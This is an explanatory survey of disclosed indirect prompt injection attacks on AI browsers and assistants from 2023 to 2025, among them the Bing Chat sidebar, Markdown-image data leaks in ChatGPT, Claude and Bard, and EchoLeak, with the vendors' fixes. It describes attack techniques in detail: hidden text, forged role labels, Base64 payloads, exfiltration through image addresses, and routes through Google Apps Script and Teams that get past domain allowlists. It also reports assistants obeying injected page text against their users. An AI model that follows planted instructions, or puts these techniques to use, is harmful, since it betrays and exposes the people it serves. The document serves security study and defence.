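# Disclosed indirect prompt injection attacks on AI browsers and browsing assistants, 2023–2025

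## How a web page can give instructions to an AI browser

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. An attacker puts instructions in something the software will later read, such as a web page, an email or an image, and the software follows them as if its user had given them. The term "AI browser" covers both chat assistants that read web pages and full browsers with a model built in. These products are especially exposed because they routinely read pages written by other people. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers demonstrated the attack on many of them, from the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser to Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The companies fixed many of the reported flaws, but some fixes lasted much longer than others.

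### Why a model can take page text for an order

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text it has so far. Its context is all the text and images it receives at once, including the maker's standing instructions, the user's request and any page content. When a user asks for a summary of a page, the browser copies the page's text into the context alongside the request. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the model receives all this as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

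He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no equivalent fix, because they do not separate data from instructions and only predict the next token. Developers can make attacks less likely to work by training a model to favour the user's instructions or by marking page text as untrusted, but he thinks neither is likely ever to rule them out.

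In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the assistant, usually to get a chatbot to break its maker's rules. Willison calls that jailbreaking and treats it as a different problem, since it mainly embarrasses the company. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content the assistant will read, without using the assistant themselves. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. The victim is the recruiter, who was only using the software normally. The first research paper on indirect prompt injection appeared in early 2023.

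How much an attacker gains depends on what the assistant can do. A browsing assistant can read web pages or search results but cannot click or type on sites, whereas an agentic browser can open pages, click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes Atlas's agent mode as working this way and says that its usefulness also makes it a more valuable target. Products that look alike can differ considerably in what they allow. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compared seven products and found that Firefox's AI mode gave the model only the main text of a page, and only after the user pressed a summary button, while Anthropic's Claude for Chrome operated sites directly.

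An attack can mislead users even if it only changes what the assistant says in the chat window. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits describes planting a document that made a browser's assistant name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The document also included an instruction to describe it as a text about butterflies if anyone asked for a summary.

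### The four steps of an attack

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave, divides the attack into four steps: setup, trigger, injection and exploit. These steps fit most of the published cases. As a harmless example, suppose that a user of an agentic browser has an account with an online supermarket and is looking at a recipe for soup.

1. A stranger has left a comment under the recipe, in white letters on a white background, asking any AI assistant that reads the page to put a tin of beans in the reader's supermarket basket. The stranger does not need to own the site. A comment box is enough.
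2. The user asks the browser to summarise the recipe. Researchers call an attack "zero-click" if ordinary use of this kind sets it off, and "one-click" if the victim must also click a link.
3. The browser copies the page into the model's context, comment included, and the model treats the comment as part of its task.
4. The browser opens the supermarket's site, which still recognises the user from the last visit, and adds the beans. The user reads a summary of the soup.

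The white lettering hides the instruction only from human readers. The model receives the same words whatever their colour, and a visible instruction can work as well if nobody reads it closely. Attackers have also moved away from blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an injection written as a dull office email about a restructuring. The email mentions in passing that the assistant has full authority to retrieve and submit an employee's details. According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss such messages, because catching them requires detecting a lie without access to the facts.

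### What an attacker needs in order to steal data

An injected instruction that adds beans to a basket is a nuisance, but stealing information requires more. In Willison's account, which is the most widely used, the assistant must have access to private data, be exposed to content that an attacker can influence, and have a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

The soup recipe already meets the first two conditions. To turn the prank into a theft, the stranger could use the comment to tell the assistant to find the first name on the supermarket account and then open a page on the stranger's own website, with that name added to the end of the address. The page doesn't have to exist, because a web server can log every address that visitors request. The stranger can therefore get the name as soon as the browser requests the page. Security researchers call this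 kind of route an exfiltration channel. Pictures, links and posted comments can all serve as one.

This theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing. An assistant without access to accounts or earlier conversations has little to steal, and one that reads only its user's own writing gives a stranger no way to insert instructions. A browser can hardly give up account access or outside content, so vendors have tended to restrict the routes by which data can leave. Willison listed more than a dozen cases in AI products from 2023 to 2025 and observed that the companies had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by locking down the route used.

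Trail of Bits extracted data even from assistants that would open only approved sites. It had the assistant request a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia with the stolen word as its first part. The subdomain did not exist, but the computer still had to look up its address, and anyone able to watch that unencrypted traffic could read the word. Trail of Bits also placed stolen data in a Google search next to very rare terms, and the search then showed up in a tool that Google offers to website owners.

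An attacker can do harm without meeting all three conditions, as the beans example shows. In a more serious case, Trail of Bits built a page that made the agent silently sign the user in to the attacker's account. The attacker could then read anything the user typed there after mistaking the account for their own.

### The same-origin policy and how an assistant gets around it

Browsers have long had a defence against one site spying on another. The same-origin policy stops one website's code from reading another website's content. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, give the exact definition. The origin of a page w consists of three parts of its address:

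o(w) = (scheme, host name, port number)

The scheme is usually http or https, and the port is a number that most addresses omit. When a script on one page tries to read data that belongs to another, the browser compares the two origins and allows access only if the scheme, host name and port all match. A shop's page loaded over http therefore has a different origin from the same page loaded over https, and adding or removing "www." also changes the origin. The rule prevents code on a malicious site in one tab from reading the balance of a bank account open in another.

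The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy a figure from a bank's page into a form on another site, because the user has chosen to move it. An agentic browser fits neither case well because it is software that handles pages as a user would. Websites recognise a returning user by cookies, small pieces of data that the browser stores and sends back, and Trail of Bits found that current agents reuse these automatically. The agent therefore sees any page it opens as the logged-in user would, including the user's mail or orders. What it reads stays in its context when it moves to another site, and Wang and colleagues identify this history as the channel through which data crosses from one origin to the next.

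Data can also cross between sites within a single page. Many pages embed a frame from another site, such as an advertisement, and the same-origin policy keeps the frame's data separate from the page's. An agent that summarises everything visible reads both. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how an injection could make the agent type such a summary into a form that automatically submits itself to the attacker. The outer page could attack the frame, or a hostile advertisement could attack the page around it, though the first attack also requires the sensitive site to allow other sites to frame it. They conclude that when an agent has this kind of access, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Wang and colleagues' tests of Comet and Atlas suggest that this resistance is not very strong.

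Trail of Bits proposes extending the policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. The agent could make requests freely while the list was empty, contact only the listed origin if there was one, and make no requests if there were two or more, because nobody could tell which site had shaped the model's output. The reasoning is sound, but the rule would greatly limit what the agent can do. An agent asked to compare two shops and order from the cheaper one could not open the second shop's site after reading the first. Wang and colleagues instead propose interrupting the agent whenever it is about to write one site's data into another and asking the user to approve. This would allow such tasks, but it relies on the user to read the warning.

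### How researchers report a flaw, and what they stand to gain

Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports the flaw privately to the company, the company prepares a fix, the researcher tests it, and the details then become public. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* explains the delay: announcing a flaw before there is a remedy can give attackers the advantage until one arrives. The guide, published by CERT/CC, a long-established American centre that coordinates such reports, makes the reporter responsible for confirming the fix. Retesting is especially important with AI browsers because a company can change a model or a filter on its own servers without outsiders seeing what changed. Chaikin and Sahib retested Comet in July 2025, one day after Perplexity's first fix, and found the fix incomplete.

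Disclosure depends on vendors being willing to accept reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. The policies accepted prompt injection less consistently (71%) than flaws defined by traditional security goals (91%). Trail of Bits did not name the products it attacked because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice and received useful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, and the other three vendors had not replied when the paper was published.

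Most of the people involved have a stake in the matter. Brave acknowledged that it found the Comet flaw while building an agent for its own browser. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's disclosures had shaped the debate in 2025 and that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, but this is Brave's own account of its influence. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, a comment on Brave's post of the same name, suggested that Brave was open to the same criticism, since he doubts that anyone can build such a browser safely.

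Security firms have products to sell, but a commercial motive does not make a confirmed flaw less real. Mindgard's *Disclosures*, a public tally of 156 reported flaws in AI systems, states that the findings feed the firm's commercial platform, and it lists 132 of the flaws as accepted by the vendors. The motive shows more in how firms present the flaws. CERT/CC's *Hype, Marketing, and Unwanted Attention* concludes that flaws with catchy names are technically no more dangerous than others, though the publicity can push a vendor to deal with them first.

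AI companies decide which reports count as flaws and how to describe the fixes. OpenAI has said that prompt injection against browsers such as Atlas may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, *Fortune*). OpenAI has an interest in saying this because it wants customers to forgive future incidents, but the statement is also consistent with David C's analysis, so there is little reason to doubt it.

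### What a staged demonstration proves

A successful demonstration proves that planted text led to a harmful action on one version of the product, with one set of permissions and one user request. This refutes any claim that the action was impossible, but it does not give a success rate, because a model may respond differently to the same input on the next attempt. OpenAI says the restructuring email, which outside researchers had reported in 2025, worked in half of its tests, but that figure applies to one long user request that told the assistant to check every source about new employees. A failed attempt proves even less, since a different wording might have succeeded.

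Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete cross-origin theft only on Atlas in agent mode. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they showed only that the preconditions were present, so theft would follow if an injection succeeded. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers from the security firm Zenity got around OpenAI's protections. The protections stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, so the researchers had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order, and it did.

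A demonstration is also not evidence that criminals use the method. In 2026, Google looked for such evidence by searching for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. SecurityWeek reported that the search found pranks, attempts to influence search rankings or keep AI agents away, and some malicious attacks. But the archive leaves out most social media, where a stranger can most easily post text on a page that many people trust.

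### Three levels at which a fix can hold

"Fixed" can mean only that the reported attack no longer works. In the soup recipe example, the browser's maker could respond to the report by deleting white text on white backgrounds before the model sees the page. The stranger could then post the same request in black text, or in Portuguese, and the beans would end up in the basket again. David C also warns against blocking known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

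A better fix also stops simple variants of the attack. The maker might train the model on thousands of planted comments until it ignores them in every colour and language that testers try. The evidence for such a fix is always the number of attempts that have failed, and a more patient attacker might still find one that works.

The strictest standard for a fix is that it closes the whole route. The maker could have the browser prepare summaries in a separate session without the user's cookies. The supermarket would then see an anonymous visitor, and no comment could affect the user's basket, even if the model accepted all of it. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of isolation, but admits that it removes much of the convenience that makes an agentic browser attractive, because the agent can no longer use the accounts its owner is signed in to. Isolation also blocks only this route, so the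 comment could still make the assistant misreport the recipe, for example by saying that the soup needs a kilogram of salt.

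## Hidden text on open pages: Bing Chat in early 2023

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chat assistant built into its search engine, in February 2023. Later that month, six researchers in Germany published the first paper on indirect prompt injection, *More than you've asked for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), and named the attack. They pointed out that earlier work had mostly assumed an attacker who types to the model directly, and they compared letting an assistant read an untrusted web page to running a stranger's program.

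The researchers already had an accidental example. When asked to look up a user who had written a critical post about it, Bing Chat read the post and was hostile to that user from then on. The researchers wanted to know what someone could achieve on purpose.

### Tests on a home-made assistant

The researchers did not yet have access to Bing Chat, so they built their own assistant. They used LangChain, an open-source library for connecting language models to other software, and text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Depending on the test, the assistant could search the web, look at the user's current page, fetch a web address, read an address book or send email. Each tool returned text that the researchers had prepared, so none accessed the real internet.

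One test used an encyclopaedia article about Albert Einstein. The user asks when Einstein was born, and the assistant retrieves the article. A hidden comment in the page's source contains an instruction to search for a meaningless keyword instead. That search brings up a second text by the attacker, which makes the assistant answer like a pirate. Splitting the attack in two keeps the planted comment short (34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context, or 1.8%), while the second text can be any length.

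In other tests, the assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server before each answer, saved an injection in its notes and followed it again in the next session, or forwarded an email containing an injection to everyone in an invented address book. The last of the six demonstrations involved GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant. A comment in one file changed the code Copilot suggested in another, though the effect was much weaker in larger programs.

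The researchers acknowledged that the attacks were fragile and that the model often drifted from the attacker's goal. In the test closest to the later Bing demonstration, the model was supposed to get the user's real name and pass it on through a web search, but it often failed to ask for the name or to send it. The attack worked once the injection made the model repeat the command in its own reply, which kept the command in the conversation. The researchers also ran every attack at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token. That makes a test easier to repeat but doesn't show how often the attack would succeed in normal use.

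It was also unclear whether newer chatbots would behave the same way, since their makers had trained them further on people's ratings of their answers. The researchers had one hint that they would, because ChatGPT, which had received such training, also began to talk like a pirate when the researchers pasted in an article with a planted instruction.

### The demonstration in the Edge sidebar

The group got access to Bing Chat after releasing the paper, Greshake explained in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. They had a demonstration online by 1 March, when Willison (2023) linked to it in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*.

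Bing Chat also ran in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where an optional setting let it see the pages the user had open. Microsoft had not explained how this worked, but Greshake found that some of the current tab's content went into Bing Chat's context when a sidebar conversation began. Greshake's demonstration page included a paragraph in font size 0, which visitors could not see.

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the paragraph. The text said that the normal assistant had broken down and that an unrestricted replacement with a pirate accent had taken over. The replacement's secret task was to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, then suggest a link to the attacker's site with the name spelled backwards in the address so that the user would be less likely to notice. The paragraph ended with a line made to look like the assistant's private reasoning,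 in which it had already accepted the task.

This last detail exploited the weakness David C describes. Chat software labels each part of the context as coming from the maker, the user or the assistant, but the labels reach the model as text, and a web page can contain text that looks like them. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, a post of 21 March, Greshake reported that imitating the labels worked on Bing.

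Bing followed the paragraph and told the user, in a pirate accent, that it was filling in for the regular Bing, which was offline. In another example, it offered to place an order and asked for the user's credit card details. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) describes a third version, in which Bing posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products.

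The victim had to have the page-reading setting switched on, open the poisoned page and start a conversation with Bing, although they did not need to ask about the page. MIT Technology Review wrote that the scam appeared without the user doing anything except visiting the site. This slightly overstates how automatic the attack was, since in Greshake's own description, the user also had to interact with Bing. For the attacker to steal a name or card number, the user had to type it into the chat and then click the link, because the information reached the attacker only when the browser requested that address.

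The sidebar had two elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, exposure to outside text and a way to send data out, but little of the third, private data. It could see the open page and the conversation, and had to get the user to supply anything else. Agentic browsers later removed that obstacle because they could read the user's accounts directly.

Greshake found that the injection stayed active while the user moved to other sites and tabs, until they reset the chat on a clean page. Roman Semenov, who adapted the demonstration, used this to make Bing send the user to their bank's website and guide them through a transaction. Bing could not click anything there, so the user would still have had to make the payment.

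Greshake and colleagues added more Bing tests to an expanded version of their paper, retitled *Not what you've signed up for*. They ran these on files on their own computers so that other people's assistants would not find the planted instructions. They got Bing to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, to keep *The New York Times* out of its answers, and to offer a fake $200 Amazon voucher with a link to a login page. They did not measure success rates, but they reported that their injections often worked on the first draft, whereas they had struggled to get GPT-3 to ask for a name. They left spelling mistakes in the injections to show how little skill was needed.

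### Professors who wrote to Bing on their own pages

During the same weeks, a few academics hid instructions on their personal web pages to see whether Bing would follow them. Bing found these pages through web search instead, so the user did not need to have the page open or the Edge setting switched on. Two of these accounts were widely shared, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Mark Riedl, a professor of AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reportedly added white text on a white background to his home page, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Willison wrote in April 2023 that Bing now described him that way. The note was no longer on Riedl's page in August 2026, but this proves little because people rewrite their home pages. The story therefore rests on accounts from the time, and later versions are less reliable. Search Engine Journal, for example, retold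 it as a trick played on ChatGPT, although the note addressed Bing by name.

The case of Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is better documented. He hid a request on his university page that Bing include the word "cow" in its output. A later copy of the page confirms that he planted the request, which is now addressed to chatbots in general. Narayanan told MIT Technology Review that the injection had worked on Bing. But the sentence the magazine printed, saying that unfortunately none of his awards were for his work with cows, came from his experiments with GPT-4. Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the result shows that the underlying model could follow the request, but not how Bing itself answered.

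### Microsoft's response

Microsoft told Vice that it was aware of the report and was taking action to protect customers. It did not dispute the demonstration, but it said the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge and advised people to be careful about sharing personal information. The claim about the preview version was fair for the sidebar but did not cover pages that Bing read through search. Greshake soon had an example of this, when Bing found Vice's article about the attack and began imitating the attack by itself. He was puzzled because he thought the article contained no injection, but Vice had quoted part of the hidden paragraph, which probably explains the imitation.

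By 21 March, Microsoft had also stopped Bing from reading any page on github.io, the domain of the free hosting service GitHub Pages. The demonstration was hosted there. Greshake wrote that he did not know why Microsoft had blocked the domain, but given the timing, his demonstration was probably the reason. He told readers to download the page and open the copy in a development version of Edge, where the attack worked as before.

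Blocking the domain stopped the reported attack only at the address where the researchers had published it. It did not fix the weakness, which was in how the model handled text once it was in the context. An attacker could move the page to another host in a few minutes, or post the paragraph as a comment on a large social media site, which Microsoft could hardly block without making the sidebar much less useful. The block also prevented Bing from reading the many harmless pages on GitHub Pages.

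Cristiano Giardina, an entrepreneur, ran into the same kind of defence a few weeks later. His site, Bring Sydney Back, used a hidden prompt of about 160 words to revive "Sydney", the erratic personality that Bing Chat had shown at its launch. Visitors again had to switch on the setting that let the sidebar read pages, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen*. The prompt stopped working in mid-May, but it worked again for a while after Giardina pasted it into a Word document and put that on Microsoft's cloud service.

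Checking the page text would have addressed the cause more directly. Greshake inferred from the outside that Bing's filters examined what users typed and what Bing replied, but not the pages it read. Microsoft's responsible AI document, *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023), is consistent with his guess. It describes classifiers that look for harmful content "submitted by users or generated by the system". But filters also have limits. The researchers wrote one injection in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and Bing decoded it and followed the instructions.

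Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security work, told MIT Technology Review in April 2023 that there was "no silver bullet" for the problem. Microsoft later tried deterrence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) reported a new rule under which Bing could demote or remove sites that attempted prompt injection. The rule gives sites that depend on search traffic a reason to comply, but it doesn't deter attackers who send victims a link directly.

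By 2025 Microsoft was relying on several layers of defence. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) lists stricter standing instructions, a technique called Spotlighting that separates untrusted text from the rest of the context, and tools to detect attacks. It describes the underlying risk much as Greshake and colleagues had, as a model treating data as instructions.

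### Which predictions came true

The 2023 paper's warning about data theft held up best. Greshake and colleagues noted that an assistant can leak information just by fetching a web address, without the user clicking anything. Bing Chat soon had such a leak, through images in its replies, and Microsoft fixed it. Years later, Trail of Bits relied on the same idea with its made-up Wikipedia subdomain.

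The researchers had also given their home-made assistant a simple notebook because they expected real products to get a similar form of memory. ChatGPT later did, and attackers planted lasting instructions in it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) describes companies that used the same method by hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a reader clicked a button, the instructions tried to make the reader's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the companies targeted real users for commercial gain.

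The expanded paper also predicted that website owners would use injections to promote themselves in AI search results. *The Guardian* tested this on ChatGPT's search. Hidden instructions to give a favourable review always produced an entirely positive one, even when the page also contained bad reviews, according to test results quoted by Search Engine Journal. In a 2024 experiment, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose hid text on his site asking AI models to portray him well. Chatbots began praising him within days, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, but Roose admitted that this might have been a coincidence.

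Crude hidden-text attacks continued after early 2023. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes a document that a researcher named Bargury prepared for sharing through Google Drive. It looked like a company's meeting policy but contained a 300-word prompt for ChatGPT in white, size-one text.

There is much less evidence for the prediction that injections would spread from one assistant to the next by email. The original test used an address book with three names, and known attacks on AI browsers through 2025 generally targeted one user at a time.

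The researchers also expected larger models to become better at following injected instructions. Bing did follow them better than GPT-3, but companies have since trained models to resist, and the simplest tricks now fail more often. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a 2026 test by a trade publication, found that one of the twelve assistants obeyed a hidden line on a web page and three warned the user about it. In January 2026, Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* described hidden prompts as a trick that AI had outgrown. That may be true of invisible text, but it is not true of visible injections, such as the restructuring email that OpenAI tested.

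## Data leaks through images in chat replies: Bing Chat, Claude and Google Bard

In Greshake's sidebar demonstration, the attacker learned the user's name only if the user typed it into the chat and then clicked a link. In spring 2023, software engineer Roman Samoilenko and independent security researcher Johann Rehberger each found a way to use images so that no click was needed, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. Chat programs displayed any image that the assistant put in a reply, and fetching the image could send part of the conversation to whoever ran the image's server.

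### How a picture can carry data

A language model writes plain text and uses a notation called Markdown for bold type, tables and images. The chat program converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages. A Markdown image consists of an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and the image's web address in round brackets. Once the chat program has converted this into an HTML image tag, the browser requests the address without asking the user, as it does for images on any web page.

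As in the supermarket theft, the stolen text goes at the end of the address, often after a question mark, which marks the start of extra information for the server.

Suppose that a user has been planning a surprise party with her assistant and then asks it about the soup recipe open in her browser. A stranger's comment under the recipe asks AI assistants to end their answers with a small picture from the stranger's website, and to put a summary of the conversation at the end of the picture's address. The assistant answers the question about soup and adds the picture. The stranger's server then records a line like this:

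```
9 May 2023 18:42:07   203.0.113.24   GET /dot.png?q=surprise%20party%20for%20Ines%20Saturday   200
```

The line contains the time, the network address of the user's connection, the request and the code 200, which means the server sent the picture. Each "%20" stands for a space. If the picture is a single transparent pixel, the user sees only an answer about soup. The attack would work even if the server sent no picture, but the user might then notice a broken-image symbol.

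### Samoilenko's poisoned clipboard

In Samoilenko's attack on ChatGPT, the victim pastes the instructions into the chat, so the assistant does not need to read web pages. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes a website whose code adds an instruction to text that a visitor copies. If the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT without rereading it, ChatGPT adds a single-pixel image to its answer, with data from the chat in the image's address. Willison (2023) linked to the paper on 14 April in a post of the same title.

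The instruction could also apply to every later answer in the same chat. In one test, Samoilenko asked ChatGPT about the tallest building in the world and the first American president, and both questions reached his server. In another, the server received Python code that ChatGPT had just corrected, including the user name and password written into it. Samoilenko found it easy to make ChatGPT send code and earlier questions, but very difficult to make it append passwords or access keys. His own example suggests that this difficulty offered little protection, because the password was sent as part of the code.

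The attack did not work every time, and when ChatGPT responded slowly, the user might notice something odd as the reply appeared. Samoilenko thought users should check what they paste and OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from displaying Markdown images. OpenAI began to act only in December 2023, when it chose to check individual web addresses instead.

### A comment that could steal the rest of the page

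Bing Chat could read web pages itself, so Rehberger's attack didn't require the user to paste text into the chat. *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a test page containing planted instructions and, further down, a secret. The user opened the page and started a conversation. Two turns later, Bing's reply included an image whose address contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation. Loading the image sent the secret to Rehberger's server. He added the delay to show how much control an attacker had over Bing's behaviour.

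Rehberger concluded that an attacker who could place a comment or an advertisement on a page could steal any other data on it. Bing Chat processed the planted text and that data together, so the same-origin policy did not separate them.

The attack matters more on pages that show private material next to other people's writing, such as an online mailbox, than on a public recipe page, which has little to steal. It also gave the attacker information that the user had never typed into the chat, though only from the open page.

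### Microsoft's repair

Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had put a fix in place. His earlier tests no longer worked. The one change he could see from outside was a Content Security Policy, a rule that a website sends to the browser listing the domains from which it may load images and other material. (Looking back in 2026, in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he dated the policy to May 2023, so Microsoft may have introduced it some weeks before telling him.)

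The policy comes with the chat page and lists the allowed image domains. The browser requests an image only if its domain is on the list. Microsoft allowed four domains, all belonging to Bing, which the assistant needed for purposes such as showing images it had created.

The list of permitted domains was a much better repair than blocking github.io had been, because it also excludes an attacker's next domain. Bing also seems to have put Rehberger's test domain on a list of suspect sites. The browser checks the list of permitted domains, so the check applies even if the model obeys the injection. Microsoft calls this a deterministic defence, meaning one that guarantees a particular attack will fail.

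In the same 2025 account, Microsoft credited Rehberger with reporting a leak through Markdown images and said it had also looked for variants and taken steps such as blocking certain untrusted links. The policy did not prevent the injection itself, so a planted comment could still make Bing give false information about the page.

### How Anthropic and Google closed the same route

Rehberger found the same leak in several other products that summer, and the companies fixed it in different ways. They published few details, so the table's last column gives his conclusions from testing each product afterwards.

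| Product | Where the planted text was | Reported (2023) | Fix confirmed (2023) | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Open web page | 8 April | 15 June | List of permitted image domains |
| Claude | Uploaded file | 12 July | 26 July | Image appears only after a click |
| Azure AI Playground | Pasted text | 24 July | 13 September | Extra space makes the Markdown invalid |
| Generative AI Studio | Pasted text | 30 August | 19 October | No images or clickable links |
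| Google Bard | Shared Google document | 19 September | 19 October | Probably a filter on image addresses |

Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes an attack that placed an instruction in the middle of a paragraph in a short biography of Albert Einstein. When a user uploaded the file, Claude put a summary of the user's earlier messages into an image address. Anthropic's fix was to add a "Show Image" button, which turned a zero-click leak into a one-click leak. Rehberger called the fix imperfect. A user who expects a picture will probably press the button.

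Microsoft fixed the leak in the Azure AI Playground, a site where developers try out models, differently from the one in Bing Chat. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, it inserted a space between the brackets of the Markdown image so that the site no longer recognised it as a picture. Google went further in Generative AI Studio, part of its cloud service, and stopped displaying images and links altogether. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* describes this as probably the best possible fix for a product that does not need them. Both leaks were less serious than the one in Bing Chat because neither product could fetch outside text on its own.

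A fix that looks for one image notation can miss another. In 2024, Rehberger retested Google AI Studio, a separate product, where Markdown tricks now worked only occasionally. When he asked the model to write an HTML image tag instead, the leak worked again. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* notes that the site had no Content Security Policy, which would have blocked the request in either notation. Google fixed the leak quickly. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* reports another leak, in NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about uploaded files.

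### The Google service that got around Bard's domain list

Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, already had a Content Security Policy when Rehberger tested it in September 2023. His test therefore shows how well Microsoft's method worked on a site with a longer list of allowed sources. Google had just given Bard access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. Since anyone can share a Google document with a stranger, an attacker could share one containing instructions that Bard might find.

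The policy blocked Rehberger's first attempt, which used his own server, but it allowed every subdomain of google.com and googleusercontent.com. Anyone can use Google's Apps Script service to write a small program and give it a web address on Google's domain. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger describes writing a program that copied any data included in its web address into a Google document of his own. The browser allowed the image request because it went to a Google domain, and Google's servers then ran Rehberger's program.

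Rehberger disguised the planted document as a notice from a legal department and included a request for the first 20 words of the conversation. He needed ten attempts, and some worked examples in the document, before Bard put the words in the right place.

When Rehberger asked a month later, Google said it had fixed the flaw. The domain list was unchanged and Bard still displayed images, so he inferred that a new filter was keeping conversation data out of the image addresses. Trusting all of Google's domains remained a weakness, and he used it again on Colab, Google's online programming notebook. Colab showed a confirmation page before opening an outside link, but he reported on Embrace The Red that it skipped the page for Google's own domains, including links to Apps Script programs.

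### EchoLeak and the Teams server

The best-known test of a domain list was EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs, the research arm of a firm selling protection for AI systems, reported in January 2025. Copilot is an office assistant that searches a user's email, files and Teams messages. It is not a browser, but it shows its answers on a web page, which Microsoft had protected with a Content Security Policy.

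The attack started with an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Microsoft used a classifier to catch injections, so Aim Labs worded the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot also had to pick this email out of a full mailbox, so Aim Labs divided it into sections with headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each one. A question about any of these subjects could then bring the email into Copilot's context, even if the recipient had not opened it.

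The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information it could see into an image address. Microsoft's filter removed outside links and images written in the usual Markdown form, but it missed Markdown's reference form, in which the text contains only a label and the address appears on a separate line.

The Content Security Policy still blocked images from the attacker's server, so Aim Labs searched the permitted domains for a service that would forward the request. The list had 29 different entries, compared with four for Bing Chat in 2023, and some covered every subdomain of a large service. A SharePoint address could fetch material from an outside server, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams address did the same without an invitation. The victim's browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams server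 then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

Willison (2025) called the Teams address an open redirect, which is an address on a trusted domain that sends the browser on to any other address. Ravia instead describes a request made by Microsoft's server. The difference matters for the fix because the policy applies only to the user's browser. The browser also checks a redirect's destination against the policy, so a redirect to the attacker's server would have failed, but a request from Microsoft's server was not subject to that check.

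Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against real users. The paper also calls EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in use, which overlooks Rehberger's work on Bing Chat and Bard. Ravia makes the narrower and more convincing claim that earlier attacks mostly required the user to direct the assistant to the poisoned material, whereas EchoLeak required only that the user ask Copilot about their work.

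### The same assistant a year later

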